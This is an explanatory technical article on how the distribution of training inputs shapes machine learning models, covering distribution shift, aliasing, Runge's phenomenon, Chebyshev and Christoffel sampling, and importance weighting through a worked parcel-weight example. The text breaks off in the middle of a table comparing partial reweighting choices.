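# How the distribution of training data shapes machine learning models, and when evenly spaced data misleads

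## Training inputs, real inputs and coverage

Machine learning fits a rule, called a model, to examples. The model turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "cat" or the floor area of a flat into a price. A person chooses a family of rules with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer then tunes the parameters until the model's outputs are close to the correct ones on the training data, a finite set of examples with known correct outputs.

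Training examples may come from a hospital's archive, a crawl of the web, or a simulator run at hand-picked settings. Some inputs turn up often, some rarely and some never. The training distribution gives the probability that a training input falls in any particular region. The use distribution does the same for the inputs a model receives once it is in use. Papers often call the training distribution the "source" distribution and the use distribution the "target" or "test" distribution. The two distributions can be the same, but they often differ. One common reason is that people who can choose their training inputs spread them evenly over a range, which looks thorough and impartial, while real inputs are concentrated in a few places and leave most of the range nearly empty.

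### One average, two distributions

A loss function scores a single prediction. For a numerical output it might be the squared difference between prediction and truth; for a category, simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What people want to keep low is the average loss, and an average needs a distribution to average over. Write f for the model, x for the input, y for the right output and ℓ for the loss. Then, in training and in use:

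L_train(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) follows P_train

L_use(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) follows P_use

E is the expected value, the average over infinitely many draws. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) set out the same pair before deriving a bound on how far the loss in use can exceed the loss in training.

If we divide the inputs into regions, the average loss is the mean loss in each region times the share of inputs that fall there, added up over all regions. Suppose there are two regions, and a model's mean loss is 1 in region A and 5 in region B. The average loss is 1.8 if 80% of inputs fall in A and 4.2 if only 20% do, even though the model and its mean loss in each region stay the same.

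Nobody can compute either average exactly, because that would require the whole population of inputs. Training instead lowers the mean loss over the available examples, called the empirical risk. For a model fixed before those examples are drawn, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use as long as the training and real distributions match. When the input distributions differ, the estimate is biased, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes, and the model that minimises it may do poorly in use.

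### What a hold-out measures

A low mean loss on the training examples also doesn't show that a model will do well on new ones, because a model could store every training example with its answer and still do no better than guessing on anything else. The usual remedy is a random hold-out, which means shuffling the data, setting part of it aside, fitting the model on the rest and computing the loss on the part set aside. *Generalization in Classification*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats measuring this test error as estimating a mean from a sample. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many, and roughly 10,000 are enough to estimate an error rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

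The 0.01 margin applies to the error rate in the population that supplied the test examples. A test set split at random from the training data comes from the training distribution, so its mean loss estimates L_train. Another hundred thousand examples from the same data would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to L_use.

The right way to split data for testing depends on what the model will be used for. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tabular data, describes two practitioners with the same table of financial transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. The transactions she will score come from the same historical pool as her training data, so a random hold-out suits her, and a split by date would understate her model's performance. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so he has to train on earlier transactions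 and test on later ones. A random hold-out would overstate how well his model will do.

A random split can greatly overstate how well a model will perform on new phones or people. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to recognise a stretch of mine gallery from small distortions of the earth's magnetic field recorded by a smartphone. On matched configurations, the random split gave a score 0.14 higher than a test on phones absent from training, and 0.41 higher than a test on people absent from training, where the maximum score is 1. Part of that gap arises because the networks read overlapping windows of one continuous recording, so a random split puts near-copies of the same few seconds in both the training and test sets. The gap therefore doesn't measure only the difference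 between distributions.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and use, while the relation of input to output, P(y given x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

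In label shift, the mix of outputs, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each output, P(x given y), stays the same. For example, a much larger share of coughing patients have flu in the flu season than in summer, but flu produces the same cough in both. According to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the same textbook, covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the output, and label shift is the natural assumption when the output (a disease) causes the input (its symptoms).

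Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), the relation between inputs and outputs. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same bottle is "soda" in one place and "pop" in another. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic shift, and also uses the term when classes missing from training appear, such as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

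Some assumption about what stays fixed is unavoidable. If the labels "dog" and "cat" were swapped while the pictures stayed the same, no amount of unlabelled data from the new situation would reveal the swap.

A person who spaces training inputs evenly creates a covariate shift on purpose. The distribution of inputs x changes, but the relation between x and y stays the same. Collecting the same number of pictures of every kind of object is a similar choice, but it creates a label shift.

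### No examples, and too few

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Chen and Xia define a point as belonging to the support if every open region around it, however small, has a probability above zero. They show that where the use distribution reaches outside the training support, the training distribution does not constrain the relation between input and output there. Two very different relations could produce exactly the same training data, which would give no reason to prefer either.

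*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that had a similar problem while developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company could easily get blood from patients but struggled to get it from healthy men, so it asked university students to donate as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity or alcohol consumption, without learning anything about the disease. The training data had few or no examples of healthy older men, whom the test would need to distinguish from patients. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of its density in use to its density in training. It cannot fill this gap, because where the training density is zero, the ratio is infinite and there is no example to weight.

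Coverage is thin when the training distribution includes a region but a realistic sample holds only a handful of examples from it. This can happen without any distribution shift. If a group makes up 5% of the true population, even a perfectly representative sample will probably lead to a less robust model for that group, as *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) points out. Unlike a gap in support, thin coverage improves with more data from the same source, since 5% of 200 people is 10 and 5% of 20,000 is 1,000.

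*Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the coverage of an input as the number of examples in the data set that are similar enough to represent it, and calls the input covered when that number exceeds a threshold. For a minority group, it cites rules of thumb of around 30 examples, or a minimum of 20 to 50. These are conventions from general statistics, and the number of examples a region needs depends on what happens inside it.

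In an experiment described in the same survey, several kinds of classifier had to predict whether a point on a plane lay inside the outline of a cat. The experimenters sampled training points at random over the picture, then deleted all those in a patch that contained an ear. The classifiers still did well overall, missing fewer than 5% of the points that belonged to the cat. Inside the patch they missed 54%, because they had joined the outline on either side and cut off the ear. When the experimenters instead deleted a patch far from the outline, performance there differed from the rest of the picture by only about 4%, because the classifiers could infer what belonged in the patch from the neighbouring points.

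### Four shapes of input data

If inputs range from 0 to 10 and there are 100 training examples, a grid places one every 0.1. Uniform random sampling gives every value in the range the same probability, so at a coarse scale both samples are spread about evenly. Up close, the random points are unevenly spaced. The widest gap between neighbouring points averages about 0.5, five times the grid's spacing, while other points nearly coincide.

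Clustered data lie in clumps with gaps between them, and ordinary data collection often produces them. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) lists video from drones crossing a city, crops photographed repeatedly on neighbouring plots, and medical images that group by patient, scanner or protocol. A thousand frames of one street provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations of streets. Randomly splitting such data into training and test sets overstates the model's performance, for much the same reason as in the mines.

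A power-law distribution applies to items ranked by frequency, such as words. The frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to i to the power minus alpha. The best-known case is Zipf's law, where alpha is close to 1. With 1,000 items and alpha equal to 1, the most common item takes 13% of all draws, the ten most common take 39%, and the rarer half of the list shares 9%. The few frequent items are the head of the distribution, and the many rare ones are its tail. In a sample of 10,000 draws, the most common item turns up about 1,340 times. The rarest typically turns up once or twice, but has roughly a one-in-four chance of not appearing at all. The sample can therefore have a hole inside the distribution's support.

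### Uniform over what?

"Uniform" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which quantity is evenly distributed. Uniform sampling over the values from 0 to 100 puts 90% of the examples between 10 and 100 and only 9% between 1 and 10. Log-uniform sampling, which is even in the logarithm, puts equal shares in those two intervals. It cannot start at zero, where the logarithm is undefined, so it requires a smallest value, and the choice of that value affects how the examples are distributed. On a range that ends at 10, log-uniform sampling puts two thirds of the examples below 1 if it starts at 0.01, and three quarters if it starts at 0.001.

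Data can also be uniform over classes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an image collection with 1,000 pictures in each of 1,000 categories, used to train a classifier for a world where some things appear in photographs far more often than others. Data that is even in one respect may also be uneven in another. Shahbazi and colleagues imagine a medical data set of adults aged 18 to 60, sampled uniformly by age. It may still be uneven for pregnant people, since proportionately fewer of them are over 40.

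### The running example

A model might take inputs from 0 to 10, such as parcel weights in kilograms at a depot that handles mostly small packets. In use, 90% of the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the other 10% between 1 and 10. If an engineer can collect 100 training examples and spaces them evenly over the whole range, only about 10 fall between 0 and 1. Other ways of choosing the 100 examples would put very different numbers in that interval.

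| Choice of the 100 training inputs | Between 0 and 1 | Between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid over values | 10 | 90 |
| Uniform random over values | about 10, usually 4 to 16 | about 90 |
| Log-uniform from 0.01 to 10 | about 67 | about 33 |
| Random draws from the use distribution | about 90 | about 10 |

The average loss in use is 0.9 times the mean loss between 0 and 1, plus 0.1 times the mean loss between 1 and 10. In the evenly spread training data, and in a random hold-out from it, these weights are reversed.

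A training set that copies the use distribution has only about one example per unit of length above 1, where the grid has ten. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, trace this conflict between matching use and covering the range to two meanings of "representative". A sample may match the population's proportions, or it may include all the population's parts whatever their size, and a sample built strictly for inclusion will most likely fail to match the proportions. They reviewed 108 papers that introduced data sets at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Including all parts figured in 66 of them and matching the proportions in 15, though a paper could use several notions. People who build data sets seem to favour coverage, at least in how they describe their work. Whether the engineer with 100 examples should do the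 same depends on how the output behaves between 0 and 1 and on what shapes the model can fit.

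## What evenly spaced points fail to show

The engineer's grid in the running example has a training input every 0.1 between 0 and 10. Suppose the true output is sin(20πx), a wave that completes one cycle every 0.1. At every grid point, 20πx is a whole multiple of 2π, so the output is zero. A function that is zero everywhere would produce the same training data, so no learning method can distinguish the two from that data. If the engineer sets aside a random fifth of the grid for testing, those outputs are zero too. A model that always predicts zero then has a test error of zero, although it is wrong by as much as 1 between the grid points.

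This effect is called aliasing. A wave sampled too sparsely looks like a slower wave, or like no wave at all. At a spacing of 0.1, sin(22πx) takes the same values as sin(2πx), a wave eleven times slower, so a model could fit a smooth, believable curve through every point and still be wrong almost everywhere else. Detecting a wave reliably takes more than two points per cycle. Halving the spacing to 0.05 gives exactly two per cycle of sin(20πx), and every output is still zero. Shifting the original grid by 0.025 makes every output 1, which looks like a constant. With 100 inputs drawn uniformly at random, the outputs scatter between −1 and 1, so the engineer at least learns that the function varies.

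Only an assumption about the function can rule out hidden waves. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, consider the set of all functions that satisfy the assumptions and match the data. The safest guess is the middle of that set, and the size of the set limits how good any guess can be. In their introductory example, the output is assumed to change by at most 1 per unit of input. Under that assumption, a function that is zero at every point of the engineer's grid stays within 0.05 of zero everywhere. The wave sin(20πx) changes at a rate of up to 63 per unit, so the assumption rules it out.

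### Runge's phenomenon

Evenly spaced points can also mislead when the function has no hidden waves. The standard example, named after the mathematician Carl Runge, is f(x) = 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a single smooth bump with height 1 in the middle and 0.04 at the ends.

If we compute f exactly at 11 points spaced 0.2 apart, exactly one polynomial of degree 10 passes through them all, because such a polynomial (a weighted sum of powers of x up to x¹⁰) has 11 coefficients. Between the centre and the next point, it stays within 0.05 of the bump. In the next three gaps outward, the largest error is 0.07, then 0.12, then 0.33. In the last gap, at x = 0.94, the polynomial's value is 1.96 and the true value is 0.04, an error nearly twice the height of the bump.

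The cause is the position of the points. The error is zero at all 11 of them, so its formula contains the product of the distances from x to each point:

f(x) − p(x) = c · x · (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x₁₁) / (1 + 25x²)

Here p is the polynomial and c is a constant. In the middle of the range, no point is much more than 1 away. Near an end, most of the points are far away, some by almost 2, so the product of the distances is large. The product's peak in the last gap is about 87 times its peak in the gap next to the centre. Dividing by 1 + 25x² reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. More data from a finer grid increases the error if the degree rises with the number of points. With 21 points and degree 20, the largest error is about 60.

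Chebyshev points cure this. To find them, mark equal steps around a semicircle and project the marks straight down onto its diameter. For 11 points this gives x = cos((2k − 1)π/22), with k from 1 to 11. Neighbouring points are 0.28 apart in the middle and 0.08 apart at the ends, and the product of distances now has the same peak height in every gap. The largest error falls to about 0.11, and with 21 points to about 0.015. (A common variant that includes both endpoints gives 0.13 with 11 points.)

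The trouble comes from combining a grid with a high-degree polynomial. If we join neighbouring points with straight lines instead, the choice of points hardly matters:

| Fit through 11 exact values of the bump | Largest error, grid | Largest error, Chebyshev points |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 10 | 1.92 | 0.11 |
| Straight lines between neighbours | 0.07 | 0.06 |

### The Lebesgue constant

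The Lebesgue constant Λ measures how much a set of points can magnify the values at those points. If every training output lies between −1 and 1, the polynomial through them stays between −Λ and Λ, and some set of outputs reaches that limit. As a formula:

Λ = the maximum over x of |ℓ₁(x)| + |ℓ₂(x)| + … + |ℓₙ(x)|

where ℓⱼ is the polynomial that equals 1 at the j-th point and 0 at all the others. For 11 points, Λ is about 29.9 on the grid and 2.5 at the Chebyshev points. Measurement errors of 0.01 in the training outputs can therefore move the curve by 0.3 on the grid. With 21 grid points Λ is about 11,000, and the same small errors can move the curve by 110.

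When the outputs are exact, the constant Λ also limits the error to at most 1 + Λ times that of the best polynomial of the same degree. The best polynomial of degree 10 differs from Runge's bump by at most 0.066, so the limit is about 2.04 for the grid and 0.23 for the Chebyshev points. The grid's actual error is 1.92, close to its limit.

As the number of points n grows, Λ grows roughly like 2ⁿ on a grid but only like log n at Chebyshev points. Points have to crowd towards the ends because polynomials can bend much more sharply there. A polynomial of degree N that swings between −1 and 1 as often as possible has swings about 1/N wide in the middle and about 1/N² wide at the ends. The gaps between Chebyshev points shrink at matching rates. The gaps in a grid shrink like 1/N everywhere, so a polynomial can still swing widely between grid points near the ends.

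### A limit on every method

People have proposed dozens of alternatives to high-degree polynomials for evenly spaced data, but Platte, Trefethen and Kuijlaars (2011) proved in *Impossibility of Fast Stable Approximation of Analytic Functions from Equispaced Samples* that all of them face the same limit. Their theorem concerns analytic functions, which are smooth enough to equal a power series around every point, and uses the condition number, the largest factor by which a method can magnify tiny changes in the data. If a method's error on a grid of n points falls at least as fast as σ⁻ⁿ for some σ > 1, for all functions analytic in a fixed region around the interval, then its condition number grows at least as fast as Cⁿ for some C > 1.

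With n evenly spaced points, the error of a stable method can at best shrink like C to the power −√n, which mathematicians call root-exponential convergence. At that rate, doubling the number of correct digits takes roughly four times as many points. At Chebyshev points, the error of polynomial interpolation falls like C⁻ⁿ, so doubling the number of correct digits takes only about twice as many.

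The proof relies on something close to aliasing. Some polynomials stay between −1 and 1 at every grid point but become much larger in between. Such a polynomial can reach about 16 with 40 points and degree 20, and about 39 with 48 points and degree 24. Scaling one of them down can make its values on the grid as small as rounding errors, while its swings between the points remain much larger. A method that is very accurate for every analytic function has to recover those swings from the tiny grid values, so it will also turn real rounding errors into large swings.

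The theorem applies to both linear and nonlinear methods. It concerns the largest error anywhere in the interval as n grows, so a method may still do better away from the ends, or work well on a particular function with a realistic number of points. Huybrechs and Trefethen (2022), in *AAA interpolation of equispaced data*, fitted ratios of polynomials with an algorithm called AAA and found that it was often very accurate, even on fairly coarse grids. Runge's bump is itself a ratio of polynomials, which helps explain why this more flexible family can succeed where polynomials fail.

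### Fewer terms than points

A simple remedy is to fit a polynomial of lower degree d by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors instead of forcing the curve through every point. With n evenly spaced points, the largest possible ratio between the polynomial's size over the whole interval and its size at those points grows exponentially in d²/n, so it stays bounded if d grows no faster than the square root of n.

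Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, proved that such a fit to n points is stable up to degree ½√n, or degree 5 for about 100 points. No other stable method on a grid converges at a faster rate. Their factor of one half is cautious. For the related task of integrating from grid values, Horning and Trefethen, in *Quadrature with Equispaced Nodes*, used a degree of about 3.3√n, or 33 for 100 points, and report that this works well in practice.

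The square root has a geometric explanation. Adcock, Platte and Shadrin (2018), in *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples*, confirmed an old rule of thumb that a fit of degree N is stable only when some N of the available points resemble the N Chebyshev points. Chebyshev points are about 1/N² apart at the ends of the interval, so an evenly spaced grid needs on the order of N² points to have one close to each of them. Most of the grid points in the middle aren't needed for stability, though they still help to average out noise.

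Clustered data can be better or worse than a grid, depending on where the clusters lie. If M points cluster towards the ends like Chebyshev points, the usable degree grows in proportion to M. If they thin out towards the ends, with a density proportional to √(1 − x²), Adcock and colleagues show that the degree can grow only like the cube root of M. Many natural measurements thin out towards the extremes of their range, which makes them worse than a grid for fitting a high-degree polynomial that has to be accurate over the whole range.

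### Choosing points to suit the model

Chebyshev points suit polynomials on an interval. For other families of functions, the Christoffel function shows where samples are most needed. Adcock (2025), in *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation*, defines it for any model that is a weighted sum of n fixed functions. (Strictly, the quantity below is its reciprocal.) At each input x,

K(x) = the largest possible value of |p(x)|² / (average of |p|²)

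where p ranges over all functions in the family and the average is over the distribution on which the fit will be judged, which here is the use distribution. A large K(x) means that some function in the family can have a tall spike at x while staying small on average. If few samples fall near x, the fit can include such a spike at almost no cost in training error.

The average of K is always n. For polynomials with n = 10 terms and a uniform use distribution, K is about 6 in the middle of the interval and 100 at each end. Sampling directly from the use distribution takes a number of examples proportional to log n times the maximum of K. For polynomials that maximum is n², so uniform sampling over the interval needs on the order of n² log n examples.

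Christoffel sampling draws inputs with a density proportional to K(x) times the density in use, and multiplies each example's squared error by n/K(x). This importance weighting keeps the original average as the target of the fit. The number of examples needed falls to the order of n log n. For ten terms and 99% confidence, Adcock's bound gives about 7,000 examples with uniform sampling and 700 with Christoffel sampling. These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, but fewer usually suffice in practice. Seshadri, Iaccarino and Ghisu (2018), in *Quadrature Strategies for Constructing Polynomial Approximations*, give a rule of thumb of n² for plain random sampling, or 100 examples here. They also note that, as the number of terms grows, the best density on an interval approaches 1/(π√(1 − x²)), which concentrates points near the ends, as Chebyshev points do.

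Training on the same distribution of inputs that the model will see in use is therefore not always the most efficient choice, even when nothing else differs between training and use. In this example, the inputs in use are uniformly distributed, but sampling the training inputs more heavily near the ends cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about n compared with uniform sampling. This gain requires knowing the family of functions in advance and being free to choose the training inputs.

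### Where even spacing works well

Some quantities have no ends because they wrap around. A compass bearing of 359 degrees is next to 0 degrees, and 23:59 is next to midnight. A grid is ideal for smooth functions that repeat in this way. The natural models are sums of sines and cosines, which can spike as high at one input as at any other, so K is the same everywhere and no region needs extra points. Platte and colleagues note that such fits on a grid are stable and reach the fast C⁻ⁿ rate that is impossible without periodicity. Aliasing can still occur if the function contains frequencies too high for the grid.

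A grid is also the best choice when we know only a limit on the function's slope and want to minimize the worst possible error. That error is proportional to the largest gap between points, which equal spacing minimizes. With 100 uniform random points, the largest gap is about five times as wide as on a grid, so the worst possible error is about five times as large.

Those larger gaps matter less if the error is an average over the range. *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions* (Krieg and Sonnleitner, 2020) studied functions with a fixed number of derivatives of limited size. If the derivatives have a fixed maximum and the error is a mean square, uniform random points are as good as the best possible points, up to a constant factor. If the error is instead the largest over the range, n random points are about as good as n/log n ideal ones. The constant factor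 can be small. *Recovery of Sobolev functions restricted to iid sampling* (2021) found that, in one high-dimensional problem, random sampling needed only about 1.5 times as many points as the best arrangement.

These theorems are compatible with the n² log n requirement for polynomials because they concern a different problem. Krieg and Sonnleitner allow any reconstruction method, including one that fits a separate low-degree polynomial around each input, while the n² log n figure applies to a single polynomial with n terms over the whole range. Krieg and Sonnleitner also weight errors evenly over the range, whereas the use distribution in the running example puts most of the weight between 0 and 1.

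### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network is a model built from layers of simple adjustable functions. Aliasing affects it as much as any other model, because training data can't distinguish between functions that have the same values at the training points. The impossibility theorem also covers networks, since it applies to any rule that turns grid values into a curve. The theorem probably matters little for networks in practice, because adding data usually reduces a trained network's error much more slowly than the root-exponential rate.

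The large swings in Runge's example, the 2ⁿ growth of the Lebesgue constant and the Chebyshev spacing are specific to polynomials. Many networks produce functions made of straight pieces, which behave more like the second row of the table above, although training doesn't guarantee that a network will join neighbouring points as neatly. The best sampling density for polynomials is therefore no reason to collect extra data at the ends of the range for a network. The principle behind Christoffel sampling does apply more widely. Adcock extends it to nonlinear models, where a similar measure of how sharply the model can spike still determines how many samples are enough.

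The results in favour of uniform random points show that the data contain enough information for a good reconstruction, but they don't show that a network trained in the usual way will find it. In *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More*, Wang and Gu (2025) cite such results as a reason to test evenly spread data on language models. They proved that training can slow down when some inputs lie very close together. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-1 13B, an older language model from Meta, on 10,000 examples chosen to be far apart. The model reached a given training loss sooner than it did with 10,000 random examples. It also scored higher on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and it matched a model trained on the full 20,000 examples.

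Part of that gain may come from leaving out near-duplicates, which add little information however the data are distributed. The two benchmarks are also not random samples from the pool of training examples. The experiment therefore supports spreading out a fine-tuning set when its examples are redundant, but does not show whether doing so lowers the average loss on inputs that cluster as the original pool does.

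## How input density steers a limited model, and what reweighting restores

Suppose the true output is y = x² and the model is a straight line, y = a + bx. The model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of a and b makes it match the curve exactly. The training distribution determines where the fitted line departs from the curve.

For any distribution of inputs, the line with the lowest mean squared error has slope b = Cov(x, x²)/Var(x) and intercept a = E[x²] − b·E[x], where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the covariance and the variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The line is y = x − 1/6, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

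If the inputs in use all lie between 0 and 0.2, the same line has a mean squared error of 0.0085 there. This is a poor fit, since the true outputs in this region never exceed 0.04 and the line predicts −0.17 at x = 0. The best line for the region is y = 0.2x − 0.0067, with an error of 0.000009, about 960 times smaller. Adding uniform data would not help, since even a million examples would only bring the fitted line closer to x − 1/6. The specialised line does badly elsewhere, however, and its error over the whole of [0, 1] is 0.116, about 21 times that of the line trained on the full range.

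### The same line in the running example

In the running example, inputs range from 0 to 10 and 90% of those in use lie below 1. If the true output is again x², the formulas above give these lines, assuming plenty of noise-free data:

| Training distribution | Best line | Mean squared error, 0 to 1 | Mean squared error, 1 to 10 | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over values | 10x − 16.7 | 150.8 | 45.0 | 140.2 |
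| Same as in use | 8x − 4 | 4.2 | 106.2 | 14.4 |

Matching the use distribution cuts the average error about tenfold, but more than doubles the error on inputs above 1. The second line is still poor below 1, where it is typically off by about 2 although the true outputs lie between 0 and 1. A line that fitted the small inputs closely would predict about 10 at x = 10, where the true output is 100, giving a squared error of about 8,100. How much a region affects the fit therefore depends on the size of the possible errors there as well as on its share of the examples.

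Adding an x² term to the model would remove the conflict between regions, because a single curve would then be right everywhere.

### When the model can represent the truth

A well-specified model is one that can represent the true relation exactly. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that for such a model the ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood fit is optimal in large samples, even if the model is used on inputs distributed differently from the training inputs. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. With normally distributed noise of constant size, this is the same as least squares.

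*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof that the true parameters maximise expected log-likelihood under both the training and use distributions. At any single input x, no other parameters have a higher expected log-likelihood, because their shortfall is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Since the true parameters are best at every input, they are also best on average over any distribution of inputs.

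The placement of the training inputs still affects how precisely a finite sample determines those parameters. Suppose the true relation in the running example is a straight line, with noise of variance 1 in the outputs. After training on 100 examples, the mean squared error in use exceeds the noise variance by about 0.033 for the grid and 0.020 for examples drawn from the use distribution. The best choice for an engineer certain of the straight line would be to place about 82 examples at 0 and 18 at 10, which lowers the excess to about 0.012. But those data could never reveal a curve, because a straight line passes through any two points.

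### Which parts of a function a flexible model learns first

Kernel regression can bend to fit very different relations. A kernel K(x, x′) is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated how the training distribution affects such a model. They split the true function into components φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which satisfy

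E[ K(x, x′) φⱼ(x′) ] = ηⱼ φⱼ(x), where x′ follows P_train

Because the average runs over the training distribution, the same kernel has different components when the training inputs lie elsewhere. The number ηⱼ, called an eigenvalue, determines how soon the model picks up component j. After n examples, the average prediction contains this fraction of it:

n ηⱼ / (n ηⱼ + κ)

Here κ depends on n, the eigenvalues and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated functions. The model has recovered half of the component when nηⱼ equals κ, and 91% when nηⱼ is ten times κ.

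With the simplest kernel, which gives linear regression, each component is a direction in the space of inputs, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance of the training inputs along that direction. The model is therefore slow to learn the effect of anything that hardly varies in training, and it never learns the effect of something that does not vary at all.

Even so, leaving out some variation can help when data are scarce. In one simulation by Canatar and colleagues, each input consisted of 120 numbers. The output depended strongly on the first 40, weakly on the next 20 and not at all on the rest. With fewer than 60 training examples, varying only the first 40 numbers gave a lower error than varying all 60 relevant ones. With more examples, varying all 60 gave the lower error, because the model could not learn the weak effects from data in which those 20 numbers never varied.

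The same researchers also searched for the best training distribution for telling handwritten 8s from 9s, with test images drawn uniformly from a fixed collection. With 30 training examples, the best distribution gave more weight to digits close to the average of their class, and it produced a lower error than sampling the collection uniformly. A distribution chosen for a small training set could do worse than uniform sampling for larger ones, and the best distributions became flatter as the training set grew. So matching the use distribution is not always optimal for flexible models either, but the search for a better one required knowing the use distribution exactly. The search relied on a formula derived with the replica method from statistical physics. That method is not fully rigorous, though the formula's predictions agreed closely with experiments on kernels and wide neural networks.

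### Fine detail where data are sparse

Neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, usually fit slow trends before fine detail. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, found how the density of the data changes this. They studied very wide networks, whose training behaves like kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. For inputs on a circle, the time needed to learn a wave of frequency k in a region of density p is proportional to

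k² / p

Learning takes four times as long when the frequency doubles, and twice as long when the density halves. Basri and colleagues tested this rule by training a two-layer network on data with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The speeds of learning were in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89, almost exactly as predicted. The effect was weaker on the surface of a sphere, where regions two, three and four times as dense as the rest were learned only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. They attribute this to sensitivity to sampling.

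In the running example, training data drawn from the use distribution would be 81 times as dense below 1 as above it. If the rule for the circle carried over, a network would need 81 times as long to learn the same wave above 1 as below it. In a given training time, it could learn waves nine times finer below 1 than above. With a grid, it would learn both regions at the same speed.

Uneven density also complicates early stopping, the practice of ending training before a network starts to fit noise. In an illustration by Basri and colleagues, the target combined a slow wave with a fast one, and the data were dense on one side and sparse on the other. The network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave on the sparse side. By then it had fitted most of the fast wave on the dense side. If the fast wave had been noise, no single stopping time would have suited both sides.

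The k²/p rule is proved only for densities that are constant within each region. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that most real training sets are highly clustered, and that researchers still observe the preference for slow trends in them, although the theory did not cover such data.

### Weighting the loss

If the training inputs have the wrong distribution, importance weighting can correct the average loss without new labels. Write p_train and p_use for the two densities. Multiplying and dividing by p_train gives

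E_use[ℓ(x)] = ∫ ℓ(x) p_use(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) · [p_use(x)/p_train(x)] · p_train(x) dx = E_train[w(x) ℓ(x)]

where w(x) = p_use(x)/p_train(x) is the weight. Here ℓ(x) is the average loss at input x, which under covariate shift is the same in training and in use.

With the engineer's grid, 10% of the training inputs lie below 1, compared with 90% of the inputs in use, so each training input below 1 gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each one above 1 gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. With enough data, the straight line fitted with these weights converges to 8x − 4, the best line for the use distribution, even though the training inputs are still uniformly distributed.

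The price is precision, because ten of the 100 examples now carry 90% of the weight. If the losses are independent and each has variance s², their weighted mean has variance s² · Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted mean of n losses has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the grid, Σw = 10 · 9 + 90 · 0.111 = 100, and Σw² = 10 · 81 + 90 · 0.0123 = 811. The effective sample size of the 100 examples is therefore (Σw)²/Σw² = 10,000/811, or about 12. Log-uniform training data starting at 0.01 would need less extreme weights, and 100 examples would have an effective sample size of about 35.

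This number is only a rough guide, since it assumes that the loss varies equally everywhere. If the true relation is a straight line with noise of variance 1, the weighted fit to the grid has an extra error of about 0.091. That is as precise as an unweighted fit to about 22 examples from the use distribution, so the formula understates the precision here. The unweighted fit to the same grid had an extra error of only 0.033, so weighting nearly triples the extra error when the model is well specified and there is no bias to correct.

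Reweighting can't make up for a region where the training data has no examples. Suppose the engineer's data stop at 5, which leaves out fewer than 6% of the inputs in use, and the true output is x². The weighted line becomes 3.7x − 1.5, which predicts 36 at x = 10 instead of 100. Its average error in use is about 72, five times that of the line 8x − 4. The weighted training loss doesn't reflect this error, because it includes no examples above 5. Correct weights should average 1 over the training distribution, so their average of 0.94 here is a warning sign. That check works only if the engineer calculates the weights from known densities and doesn't rescale them.

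### Partial correction

A compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the unweighted fit and setting it to 1 gives full importance weighting. For the straight line and the grid, with true output x², the choices compare as follows:

| Power λ | Weights below and above 1 | 100 examples count as | Line with plenty of data | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
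| 0 | 1 and 1 | 100 | 10x − 16.7 | 140.2 |
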